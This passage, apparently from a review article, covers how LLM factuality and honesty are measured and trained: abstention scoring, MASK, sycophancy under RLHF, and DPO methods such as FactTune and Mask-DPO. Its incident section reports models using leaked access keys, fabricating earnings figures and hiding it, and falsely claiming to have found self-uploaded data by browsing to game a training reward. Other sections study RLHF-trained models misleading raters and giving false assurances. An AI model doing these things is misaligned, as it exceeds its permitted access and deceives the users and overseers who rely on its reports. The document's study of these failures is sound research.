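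They propose to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it in the question, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The average score for answering is then

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

Answering pays when this is greater than zero. Multiply through by $1-t$, which is positive:

$$p(1-t)-(1-p)t>0.$$

The two terms containing $pt$ cancel, which leaves $p>t$. A model that maximises its score will therefore answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 points at $t=0.75$ and 9 points at $t=0.9$. At $t=0$ there is no penalty for a wrong answer, as in an ordinary test.

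AA-Omniscience uses the scoring for $t=0.5$, which gives the cautious model in the table 40 and the guessing model 20. At $t=0$ the guessing model leads, 60 to 50. Their scores are equal at $t=0.25$ because the guessing model attempts 40 more questions and gets 10 of them right and 30 wrong, a success rate of 25%. At $t=0.9$ even the cautious model scores −40, because only 83% of its attempts are right.

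The F-score in SimpleQA Verified also discourages some guessing, but less transparently. If $n$ is the number of questions, $a$ the number of attempts and $c$ the number of correct answers, the formula simplifies to $F=2c/(n+a)$. One more attempt, with probability $p$ of being correct, raises the F-score on average when $p>c/(n+a)$, which is half the current F-score. The cautious model should therefore guess whenever it has better than a 31% chance of being right. Weaker models have a lower threshold and so more incentive to guess. A model with an F-score of 0.20 gains from guesses that are right only 11% of the time.

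Kalai and colleagues' rule is a clear improvement on plain accuracy, but it has limits. Somebody has to choose $t$, and the right value depends on the stakes, which are higher for a drug dose than for a pub quiz. The rule needs a question with a known answer, so it is hard to apply to a long essay. It also does not score how confident the model says it is. With $t=0.5$, a model that is 55% sure earns the same score whether it states its answer as certain or says it is 55% sure. Researchers have also used similar penalties as training rewards, where the choice of numbers has larger consequences.

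Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To measure it, researchers ask the model for a confidence with each answer, sort the answers into bands such as 70–80%, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each band. It is zero when they match in every band, for example when a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence. A model that reports 60% for every answer and is right on 60% of them also has zero error, but its confidence scores don't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones.

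### Prudence and over-conservativeness

All of these scores describe a model at one moment. To judge training, it also helps to know which answers changed. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) compares a model's answers to each question before and after training and calculates two scores.

The prudence score concerns questions that the model did not answer correctly before training and still does not answer correctly afterwards. It is the share of these on which the trained model says that it does not know. The over-conservativeness score concerns questions that the model answered correctly before training, and is the share on which it now abstains. The paper averages prudence with 100% minus over-conservativeness to get an overall honesty score:

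$$S_{\text{honesty}}=\tfrac12\big(S_{\text{prudence}}+(1-S_{\text{over-cons.}})\big).$$

Suppose training turns the guessing model in the table into the cautious one. It abstains on 10 of the 60 questions it used to get right and 30 of the 40 it used to get wrong. Its over-conservativeness is 10 out of 60, or 16.7%, and its prudence is 30 out of 40, or 75%, for an honesty score of 79.2%. If the model had instead started with 50 right and 50 wrong, and abstained only on questions it used to get wrong, the final totals would be the same, but over-conservativeness would be zero, prudence 80%, and the honesty score 90%. Testing only the final model cannot distinguish these two cases, even though training suppressed ten correct answers in the first.

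The paper's experiments fine-tuned LLaMA2-Chat-13B on supervised examples and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Without this fine-tuning, prompting the model to admit ignorance gave a prudence of 33.8% and an over-conservativeness of 12.5%. The best training method sampled ten answers to each question and replaced the wrong ones with admissions of ignorance, so the training data contained more abstentions on questions the model usually got wrong. This doubled prudence to 67.7% but raised over-conservativeness to 15.9%. Accuracy was 68.9%, down from 73.7% for the original model.

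A model that never abstains has an honesty score of 50%, because its prudence and over-conservativeness are both zero. A model that always abstains also scores 50%. The useful range therefore starts at 50%, and a score of 60% is only a modest gain. Because the metric uses correct answers as a proxy for knowledge, replacing a lucky guess with "I don't know" counts as over-conservative, even though abstaining was honest.

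### Testing whether a model contradicts its own belief

MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, tests for lying by comparing a model's answers with the belief inferred from its responses to neutral questions. The measures described so far cannot detect lies because they compare answers with facts or with earlier answers. In MASK, one prompt pressures the model to say something false, for example by asking it to defend a company with an embarrassing record. A grader then checks whether the resulting statement contradicts the belief, and the honesty score is the share of cases with no contradiction.

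MASK compares a model's belief with the true answer in a separate step, to produce an accuracy score alongside the honesty score. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and many models that did well on tests of truthfulness often lied under pressure. Those models would have counted as improvements on a factuality benchmark.

Some of the responses that MASK counts as lies arguably show obedience instead. If a user asks for a one-sided press release and gets one, perhaps nobody is deceived about what it is. A tester has to infer from the setting whether the model intended anyone to believe the statement. MASK also doesn't count bluffs as lies, so a model could score high while hallucinating freely. Ideally, anyone who claims that DPO or GRPO made a model more honest would have results from tests of both lying and hallucination.

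### Deployed models in 2026

The companies that sell the leading models now separate these measures, but report them in ways that make comparison difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, on sensitive conversations, reports that accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 46% to 44% between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, while the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. For each version, the two figures add up to about 95%, which suggests that both are percentages of all questions and that the model abstained on only about one question in twenty. By Artificial Analysis's definition, the same results would give hallucination rates of about 91% and 93%.

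The denominator also affects how large an improvement looks. For GPT-5.2, which OpenAI described in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a summary by the site Aigazine gives an error rate of 0.8% per claim, down from 1.5% for GPT-5.1, a fall of 47%. In the same evaluation, 5.8% of responses had at least one major error, down from 8.8%, a fall of 34%. The model will seem much more reliable to a reader who sees only the 0.8% figure than to one who sees only the 5.8% figure.

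In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol. According to van Weelie (2026), in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna*, the company measured about 68% fewer responses with a factual error than for GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. Van Weelie also reports that OpenAI tuned the new version to give shorter and more direct answers. Shorter answers can lower this error rate even if the individual claims are no more accurate. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 9.6% of ten-claim answers contain an error, against 4.9% of five-claim answers.

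According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the document that accompanied the update, paying users of the new Sol have a slider for how much effort the model puts into a response. A single trained model can therefore have several error rates, depending on the setting.

The autumn releases kept these tests separate. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Sol and Luna bring advances in factuality and alignment to cheaper models. Its safety document for them, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, has separate headings for hallucinations, avoiding deceptive interactions with users, jailbreaks, and health. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, also includes a separate deception test. Separate tests are better than a single safety score, and they follow from the distinction MASK draws between being wrong and misleading someone.

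None of these figures can be credited to DPO, GRPO or any other single algorithm. Between releases, a company may change the pre-training data, model size, fine-tuning examples, rewards, time spent reasoning and access to web search. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* says that the company trained the two models with "similar methods" to GPT-6 Astra, which does not identify an algorithm. Isolating an algorithm's effect requires starting from the same model, using the same data and amount of training, and changing only the loss. Even Pant's small experiment did not meet these conditions. The SFT model was trained for two passes through the data, updating all its parameters, while the DPO model was trained for one pass, updating only a small set of added parameters.

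### A fabrication that question-answering tests would miss

*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published by OpenAI on September 16, 2026, includes six reports of worrying behaviour that OpenAI had observed in the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes that all six involved unreleased research models or training runs. In one, a model answering questions about company earnings searched public code repositories for leaked access keys, found one and used it. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up.

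李's article *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes a model that could not find the data it needed, invented "plausible" historical values and concealed this until someone asked about it directly. This is worse than a bluff about a birth year because the model had just searched and failed, so its own record of the task contained the evidence that it lacked the data.

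SimpleQA would not catch this. It has short questions with known answers, and a model can do well by knowing many facts and abstaining on the rest. The invented values were a step in a longer task, where there may be no reference answer to compare them with. A claim-by-claim check could find that the numbers lacked support, but not that the model had hidden how it got them. The model admitted the fabrication when asked, which suggests a better test, close in design to MASK. An evaluator could have the model complete a task in which some of the data is missing, then ask it directly where each number came from and compare its answer with the account it gave in the task.

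Another incident, reported by Constantin, involved unreleased models uploading data to temporary file-hosting services so that they could cite it. In 李's account, a model finished a coding task, put its answer on the internet and falsely claimed to have found it by browsing, which earned it a reward in training. A verifier that only checks whether a cited page supports a claim would pass such an answer, because the page exists and contains what the model wrote.

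## Training on human approval: persuasive errors and flattery

People originally supplied the labels for preference training. Researchers have found evidence that training on human approval can reduce fabrication, and that it can also make fabrications more convincing.

### Raters who can check against a text

The favourable evidence came first. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by fine-tuning it on example answers, then applying RLHF using rankings by about 40 contractors.

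In closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied article, an answer should contain only information from the input. GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers on these tasks and InstructGPT in 21%. InstructGPT's rate was lower even though the contractors who ranked its training answers put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness.

The original GPT-3, used for comparison, had seen neither the example answers nor the rankings, so some or all of the improvement may have come from the examples rather than the rankings. Contractors also judged what counted as invented, so any invention disguised well enough to fool them would have lowered the measured rate. The result covers only summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text, which together made up 8.7% of the prompts people gave the model.

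On TruthfulQA, whose questions come without a source text, the gains were small, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness rather than honesty because, they wrote, they could not infer the model's beliefs.

### Raters with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks on which people struggle to check the answer. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of coding challenges.

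They trained small models with PPO, using three rewards. For the passages, one reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and a more general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise, which roughly imitated how people checked code in a pilot study.

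Wen and colleagues then paid people to judge 250 outputs per model, with a bonus for correct judgments. Thirty-five people judged the answers about passages and had three minutes for each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around fifteen minutes to read. Ten students judged the programs, and they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
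|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase comes from how the model presented its errors. Carelessness by the raters is unlikely to explain the increase, since they used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

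The trained model's output supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one case, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program from before training.

### A failed replication

Later work made this evidence much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reward models for the passage task received a question, two possible answers and an argument, but not the passage. They could therefore reward plausibility but could not check correctness. The code also cut the passage given to the language model to a few hundred tokens. In about 87% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough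 to determine the answer.

This explains why accuracy did not improve. With the general reward, it went from about 52% to about 50%, which is chance. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the new model but left out the missing text again, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from providing the full passage.

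Wen's team told them that the information was limited by design, because real raters also lack information. That is reasonable to study, but the original paper did not mention it and presented the setup as standard. A developer who found that a reward model could not see the relevant document would fix the problem.

The replication covers only one of the three settings and did not involve human raters, so it is unknown whether people would accept the repaired model's remaining wrong answers more readily than before. The programming result also partly survives, because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, which is less drastic. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

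Together with InstructGPT, the results suggest that approval training improves factuality when the rater can check the answer. InstructGPT's raters could compare a summary with its source, while Wen's reward models did not have the passage to check against. The repaired experiment is the best support for this explanation, but it restored the passage to the language model and the reward model at the same time, so we can't separate the effect of better checking from the effect of giving the language model the information it needed.

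### Preferring agreement to truth

Even a rater with enough time may favour an answer because it agrees with the user. A model's tendency to give such answers is called sycophancy. To look for its origin, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors that people would prefer an answer, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

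A small preference like this can have a large effect after training. Under the RLHF objective, which DPO shares, a reward gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. If raters choose agreement over correction 56% of the time, the reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model is $\log(0.56/0.44)\approx0.24$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the odds of agreement grow about elevenfold. A model that agreed with mistaken users 10% of the time before training would do so 55% of the time afterward. If raters instead chose the correction 56% of the time, the rate would fall from 10% to 1%.

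*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this process, in which biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more sycophantic model. It proposes a training method that prevents any increase in agreement while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one ordinary training would produce.

Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test whether a reward model and human raters favor corrections or sycophantic answers when the user is wrong. The reward model, which was used to train Claude 2, scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction higher when it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer explained corrections, though less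 reliably on harder misconceptions. The test was demanding because the sycophantic answers were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

The general preference for agreement looks weaker in more recent data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how strongly the preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user in three datasets. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in the Helpful-Harmless data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

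When users made invalid moral claims, however, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The bias in human feedback therefore depends on who does the rating and what they are asked to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they did not show how much sycophancy training on each would produce.

The researchers ran GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge model in place of human raters. The judge scored answers using rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. One rubric, for social harmony, favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasise such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained to suppress them. This three-point difference is modest, especially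 since the researchers had picked 20 values likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model came from users' ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

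OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI's tests also relied on approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and its tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and could not block a launch.

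This is good evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. It also said user memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found such an effect without further training. Putting a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models.

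### From a fooled rater to a dishonest model

A sincere error can also fool a rater, so this evidence doesn't show that preference training makes models dishonest.

Wen and colleagues did not measure what their model believed. On the passage task, the model had to choose between two answers and could not abstain, and it usually had not seen enough of the text to know which was right. The evidence it invented was a bluff, which is dishonest only under the wider definition. The researchers also tested a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on theirs. They concluded that detectors built for deliberately trained deception may miss deception that arises unintentionally. The result could also mean that the model had no internal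 representation of being wrong.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, came closer to testing honesty. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. In their scenarios, a shopping assistant sees a list of product features that the customer can't see, and the customer asks whether a product has a particular feature. They estimated the model's belief $p$ that a statement was true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and recorded its actual claim $y$ as 1 for true and 0 for false. Their Bullshit Index is

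$$\text{BI}=1-|r(p,y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. A model that always says what it believes scores near 0, and so does one that always says the opposite, since a consistent liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. A score near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

After RLHF the index rose by 0.285, but the model's claims are easier to interpret. When the list did not say whether the product had the feature, Llama-3-8B said so 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. False assurances that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% in these cases, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the list showed that the feature was missing. The model's estimated beliefs did not deteriorate in the same way, so it seems to have kept the information and stopped reporting it. That is dishonesty even under the narrower definition, if the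 multiple-choice answers reveal what the model believes.

The models behind this result, however, were trained on ratings from a language model rather than people. They came from *RLHS*, an earlier paper by the same group (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and judged the assistant without seeing the feature list. The effect was also much smaller on a broader test covering 100 assistant roles, where unverified claims rose by about 9.4%, compared with 55.6% in the shopping scenarios. A judge model identified those claims, and people who applied the same categories agreed with one another only slightly. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for satisfying uninformed customers can make it dishonest, but not that preference training usually does.

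### Would better-informed raters solve the problem?

If raters can't tell what is true, giving them more information should help. *RLHS* tested this by simulating what happened after each purchase and showing the simulated customer the outcome before they rated the assistant. With immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to customers fell below zero, but with ratings after the outcome, both rose. Results improved with both PPO and DPO, which suggests that what raters knew mattered more than the algorithm.

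Wen and colleagues also tested an ideal reward, given only for correct answers. Accuracy rose, and people accepted far fewer of the model's errors than they did when it was trained on approval. But approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the passage task, this was because the model's explanations were unconvincing and left raters unsure. A company choosing between models by approval could easily have rejected the more accurate one.

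Even a perfect rater can choose only among the answers it is given. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used a scorer to select the best answer from each set. About 75% of the answers selected by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always preferred the truth still selected sycophantic answers about 25% of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful answer.

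Better information removed much of the effect in these experiments, but it is harder to supply in practice. A shopper soon discovers whether a television has the promised resolution, but someone who reads a false date in a biography may never find out. Other researchers have proposed helping raters with critiques written by a model, or with debates between models. Wen and colleagues point out that few of these researchers had tested such help on actively misleading errors.

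Raters also need the right instructions about uncertainty. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of what can be known. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging, whether or not there was real doubt.

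## DPO on answers ranked by fact-checking: FactTune and its successors

If raters approve of errors they can't detect, one remedy is to label preference pairs by fact-checking the answers instead. Checking by hand is slow and expensive. Annotating 505 biographies for FActScore cost about $2,000, and professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes for each biography. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) automated the check and used the results to label pairs for DPO. This method is called FactTune, and several later methods build on it.

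### How FactTune builds its pairs

FactTune starts by sampling several answers to each prompt. Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies of each of 355 well-known people. They also used GPT-3.5 to write six questions about each of 200 common medical conditions, and sampled six answers to each question. They set aside 59 of the people and 50 of the conditions for testing.

GPT-3.5 then splits each answer into single-fact claims, which FactTune scores in one of two ways. One is FActScore, which uses a small model trained for fact-checking to judge each claim against Wikipedia.

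The confidence version needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, so that "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" The question must be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also elicit "basketball". Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times, a program groups the matching answers, and the claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. The full response's score is the average of its claims' scores.

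This second score measures how consistently the model answers the question, but not whether its usual answer agrees with the claim. If a biography includes the claim that Ma plays the flute, and 19 of the model's 20 answers are "cello", the false claim still scores 0.95. The method therefore favours answers about subjects on which the model is consistent, and consistency is only loosely related to accuracy.

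Finally, every two answers to the same prompt with different scores form a pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen answer. Ten biographies of one person make up to 45 pairs, so the 296 people used for training supply up to 13,320. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers and then ran DPO on the pairs.

### Fewer errors or shorter answers

A model can make fewer false claims just by making fewer claims. Tian and colleagues reported the average numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer, so readers can check whether this happened. Each cell of the table lists the correct claims first.

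| Model and task | Fine-tuning only | FactTune, Wikipedia | FactTune, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

With Wikipedia labels, errors fell by between 29% and 69%, and the number of correct claims rose in all four cases. Shorter answers explain only part of the drop in errors. Llama-1's biographies shrank from about 26 claims to 19. If the remaining claims had been wrong as often as before, each biography would have averaged 8.7 errors instead of 3.8, so the shorter length accounts for about 40% of the drop. Llama-2's biographies got longer, so length explains none of their improvement.

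The confidence version looks weaker. Llama-1's biographies lost almost half their claims, including nearly a quarter of the correct ones, and by the same calculation the cut in length accounts for about 63% of the fall in errors. In Tian and colleagues' own table, errors rose in Llama-1's medical answers, which contradicts their conclusion that training with either score "reliably" reduces incorrect facts.

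The gains were also smaller for a model already trained with RLHF. Llama-2-Chat's errors fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography with Wikipedia labels, but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer.

FActScore both labelled the training pairs and graded the test, so the model could have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to check answers from Llama-1 against Wikipedia. These checks showed accuracy rising from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions, so most of the improvement is real, at least when judged against Wikipedia. However, GPT-4 rated the new answers as less conversational than the fine-tuned model's in 66% to 78% of cases, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order.

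*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) continues work on the confidence version. It ranks answers by how well their individual facts agree across several samples, again without an outside source. The method beat a baseline trained with outside supervision by an average of 1.95 points on two long-answer datasets.

### Factuality pairs only for questions of fact

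FactTune trained models to write biographies or answer medical questions. An assistant also gets requests for fiction, such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon, and fact-checking that story would be a poor way to judge its quality. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried in *FLAME* to make factuality training part of an assistant's general training, using Llama-2 70B.

They began by measuring how ordinary preference training affects factual accuracy. A model fine-tuned on human-written answers wrote biographies with an average of 21.1 correct and 26.8 incorrect claims. DPO on pairs of answers labelled for how well they followed instructions raised the averages to 24.6 correct and 35.0 incorrect. The biographies became 22% longer and gained more than two incorrect claims for each additional correct one.

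FLAME keeps those pairs and adds a second set. The fine-tuned model classifies each prompt by whether it calls for a factual answer. For prompts that do, a checker with access to retrieved documents scores several of the model's answers, and the best and worst form a factuality pair. Lin and colleagues discard the pair if the two answers' instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5 on a five-point scale. In the fine-tuning stage, they also replace the human-written answers to factual prompts with the pre-trained model's own, because human answers may contain facts that the model doesn't know.

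Compared with the ordinary pipeline, the share of correct claims rose from 42.3% to 47.9% on biographies, from 41.6% to 48.7% on factual prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and from 52.9% to 58.9% on FAVA, a set of questions on varied topics. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's answers on AlpacaEval 51.2% of the time, so the model was no less helpful. The factuality pairs account for only 1.6 of the 5.6 points gained on biographies, and the new fine-tuning data accounts for the rest. On AlpacaEval and FAVA, the pairs account for about two-thirds of the gain.

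Restricting the factuality pairs to factual prompts gives up a little accuracy to keep the model helpful. In a version with the original fine-tuning data, 45.0% of claims in biographies were correct with the restriction, compared with 46.8% when the pairs were built from all prompts. The judge preferred the model's answers 51.7% of the time with the restriction and 46.8% without it.

The full method also did not eliminate the increase in errors from preference training. Its biographies averaged 28.5 errors, up from 19.5 just before DPO, although correct claims also rose, from 19.9 to 25.9.

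When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the FLAME model wrote a relatively short biography, while the ordinary DPO model wrote a detailed one full of errors. The short biography is better for factuality, but the model still isn't quite being honest about what it doesn't know. A reader can't tell whether it left out details because it was unsure of them or because there was nothing more to say.

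### Training on sentences instead of whole answers

Both methods label a whole answer as chosen or rejected, although most long answers mix true and false sentences. Suppose the chosen answer has four true sentences and one false one, and the rejected answer has two true and three false. DPO then raises the probability of the false sentence in the chosen answer and lowers the probability of the two true sentences in the rejected one.

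Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, leave those three sentences out of the loss. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, each given the ones before it, so it is easy to drop some of the terms. Write $T_w$ for the true sentences in the chosen answer and $F_l$ for the false sentences in the rejected one. Then

$$M_w=\sum_{s_i\in T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})},\qquad M_l=\sum_{s_j\in F_l}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})},$$

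and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta M_w-\beta M_l)\big].$$

This is the DPO loss with some sentences omitted from the sum. Those sentences still appear in the context $s_{<i}$, so the model may learn to write a true sentence after a false one, but the loss does not directly train it to write the false one.

The method needs a label for every sentence. Gu and colleagues got these labels by running ANAH-v2, a model trained to mark hallucinated sentences, on answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote to 8,046 questions. They tested on 177 questions about other topics and used ANAH-v2 again to score the answers. The share of sentences it judged true rose from 49.2% to 77.5% with the mask, and to 68.4% with DPO without the mask.

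FActScore, which was not used in training, shows a much smaller improvement on the same questions. The model's score rose from 19.4% to 25.6%, compared with 23.4% for DPO without the mask. The number of correct claims per answer stayed at about 5.9, while the number of false or unsupported claims fell from 21.3 to 18.6. The mask seems to help, but its advantage over plain DPO is about two points on FActScore and about nine on the measure that supplied the training labels.

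On biographies, which were outside the training domain, FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. Incorrect claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. At the original error rate, the shorter biographies would have contained 17.9 incorrect claims each, so about five-sixths of the reduction in errors came from writing less. FactTune, which Gu and colleagues applied to the same model, scored slightly lower at 38.0% but kept 15.9 correct claims per biography, which some users would prefer.

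Gu and colleagues argue that their training changed the model's knowledge and did not just make good answers more frequent. To test this, they sampled up to 256 answers per question and kept the best one, reasoning that the original model would catch up if it could already produce equally good answers. The trained model led by 22.9 points with one sample and by 13.1 with 256, whereas DeepSeekMath found no comparable gain in mathematics. However, ANAH-v2 both picked the best answers and graded them, and an answer can have a high share of true sentences because it says little. The remaining lead could therefore have arisen without the model learning any new facts.

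### Prompts of an unfamiliar kind

The main objection to this line of work is that its test prompts are too similar to its training prompts. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models only on biographies, using FActScore to label about 2,750 pairs for each. They tried DPO and four related methods, including CPO, which, like ORPO, adds a fine-tuning term and needs no reference model.

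They then tested the models on 44 new biographies and three unfamiliar tasks. The first task had 100 open-ended requests from FAVA, such as explaining what a company does. The second had 986 questions with a false premise, which the model should point out. The third had 946 short-answer questions, such as which languages the actress Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as percentages. The "single facts" rows show a remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose.

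| Training | Biographies | Open-ended | False premise | Short answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| DPO | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| DPO + single facts | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| CPO | 91.3 | 71.4 | 59.9 | 67.2 | 72.5 |
| CPO + single facts | 90.2 | 69.6 | 92.4 | 75.4 | 81.9 |

DPO raised the model's scores by 5.6 points on biographies and 3.2 on open-ended answers, but lowered them by 27 points on false premises and 4 on short answers. A developer who tested only biographies would have released a model that was less truthful than before, on average, across these tasks.

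Llama-2-7B-Chat was bad at spotting false premises before DPO, which raised its score on that task from 23.0% to 36.2% and its average over the four tasks from 58.4% to 62.8%. The claim that gains on unfamiliar prompts are minimal or negative is therefore too strong for Llama-2, though it holds for Llama-3.

Yuan and colleagues considered two explanations. Training might have been too superficial to change the model's behaviour on other tasks, which they call under-alignment, or the model might have learned irrelevant features of the biographies and applied them elsewhere, which they call over-alignment. To test these, they had the trained model write answers and checked, at each token, whether the original model would have ranked that token lower. Such shifts were about three times as common in biographies as in open-ended answers, so they attributed the problem to under-alignment.

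That is a reasonable explanation for the small gains on open-ended requests, which are the ones they examined. It can't explain the losses on false premises, because a 27-point drop is a large change in behaviour. The token analysis also used Llama-2, which had no such loss. One possible cause of the losses is that biography prompts never contain a mistake to point out, so the training rewarded the model for accepting whatever the prompt assumed. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.

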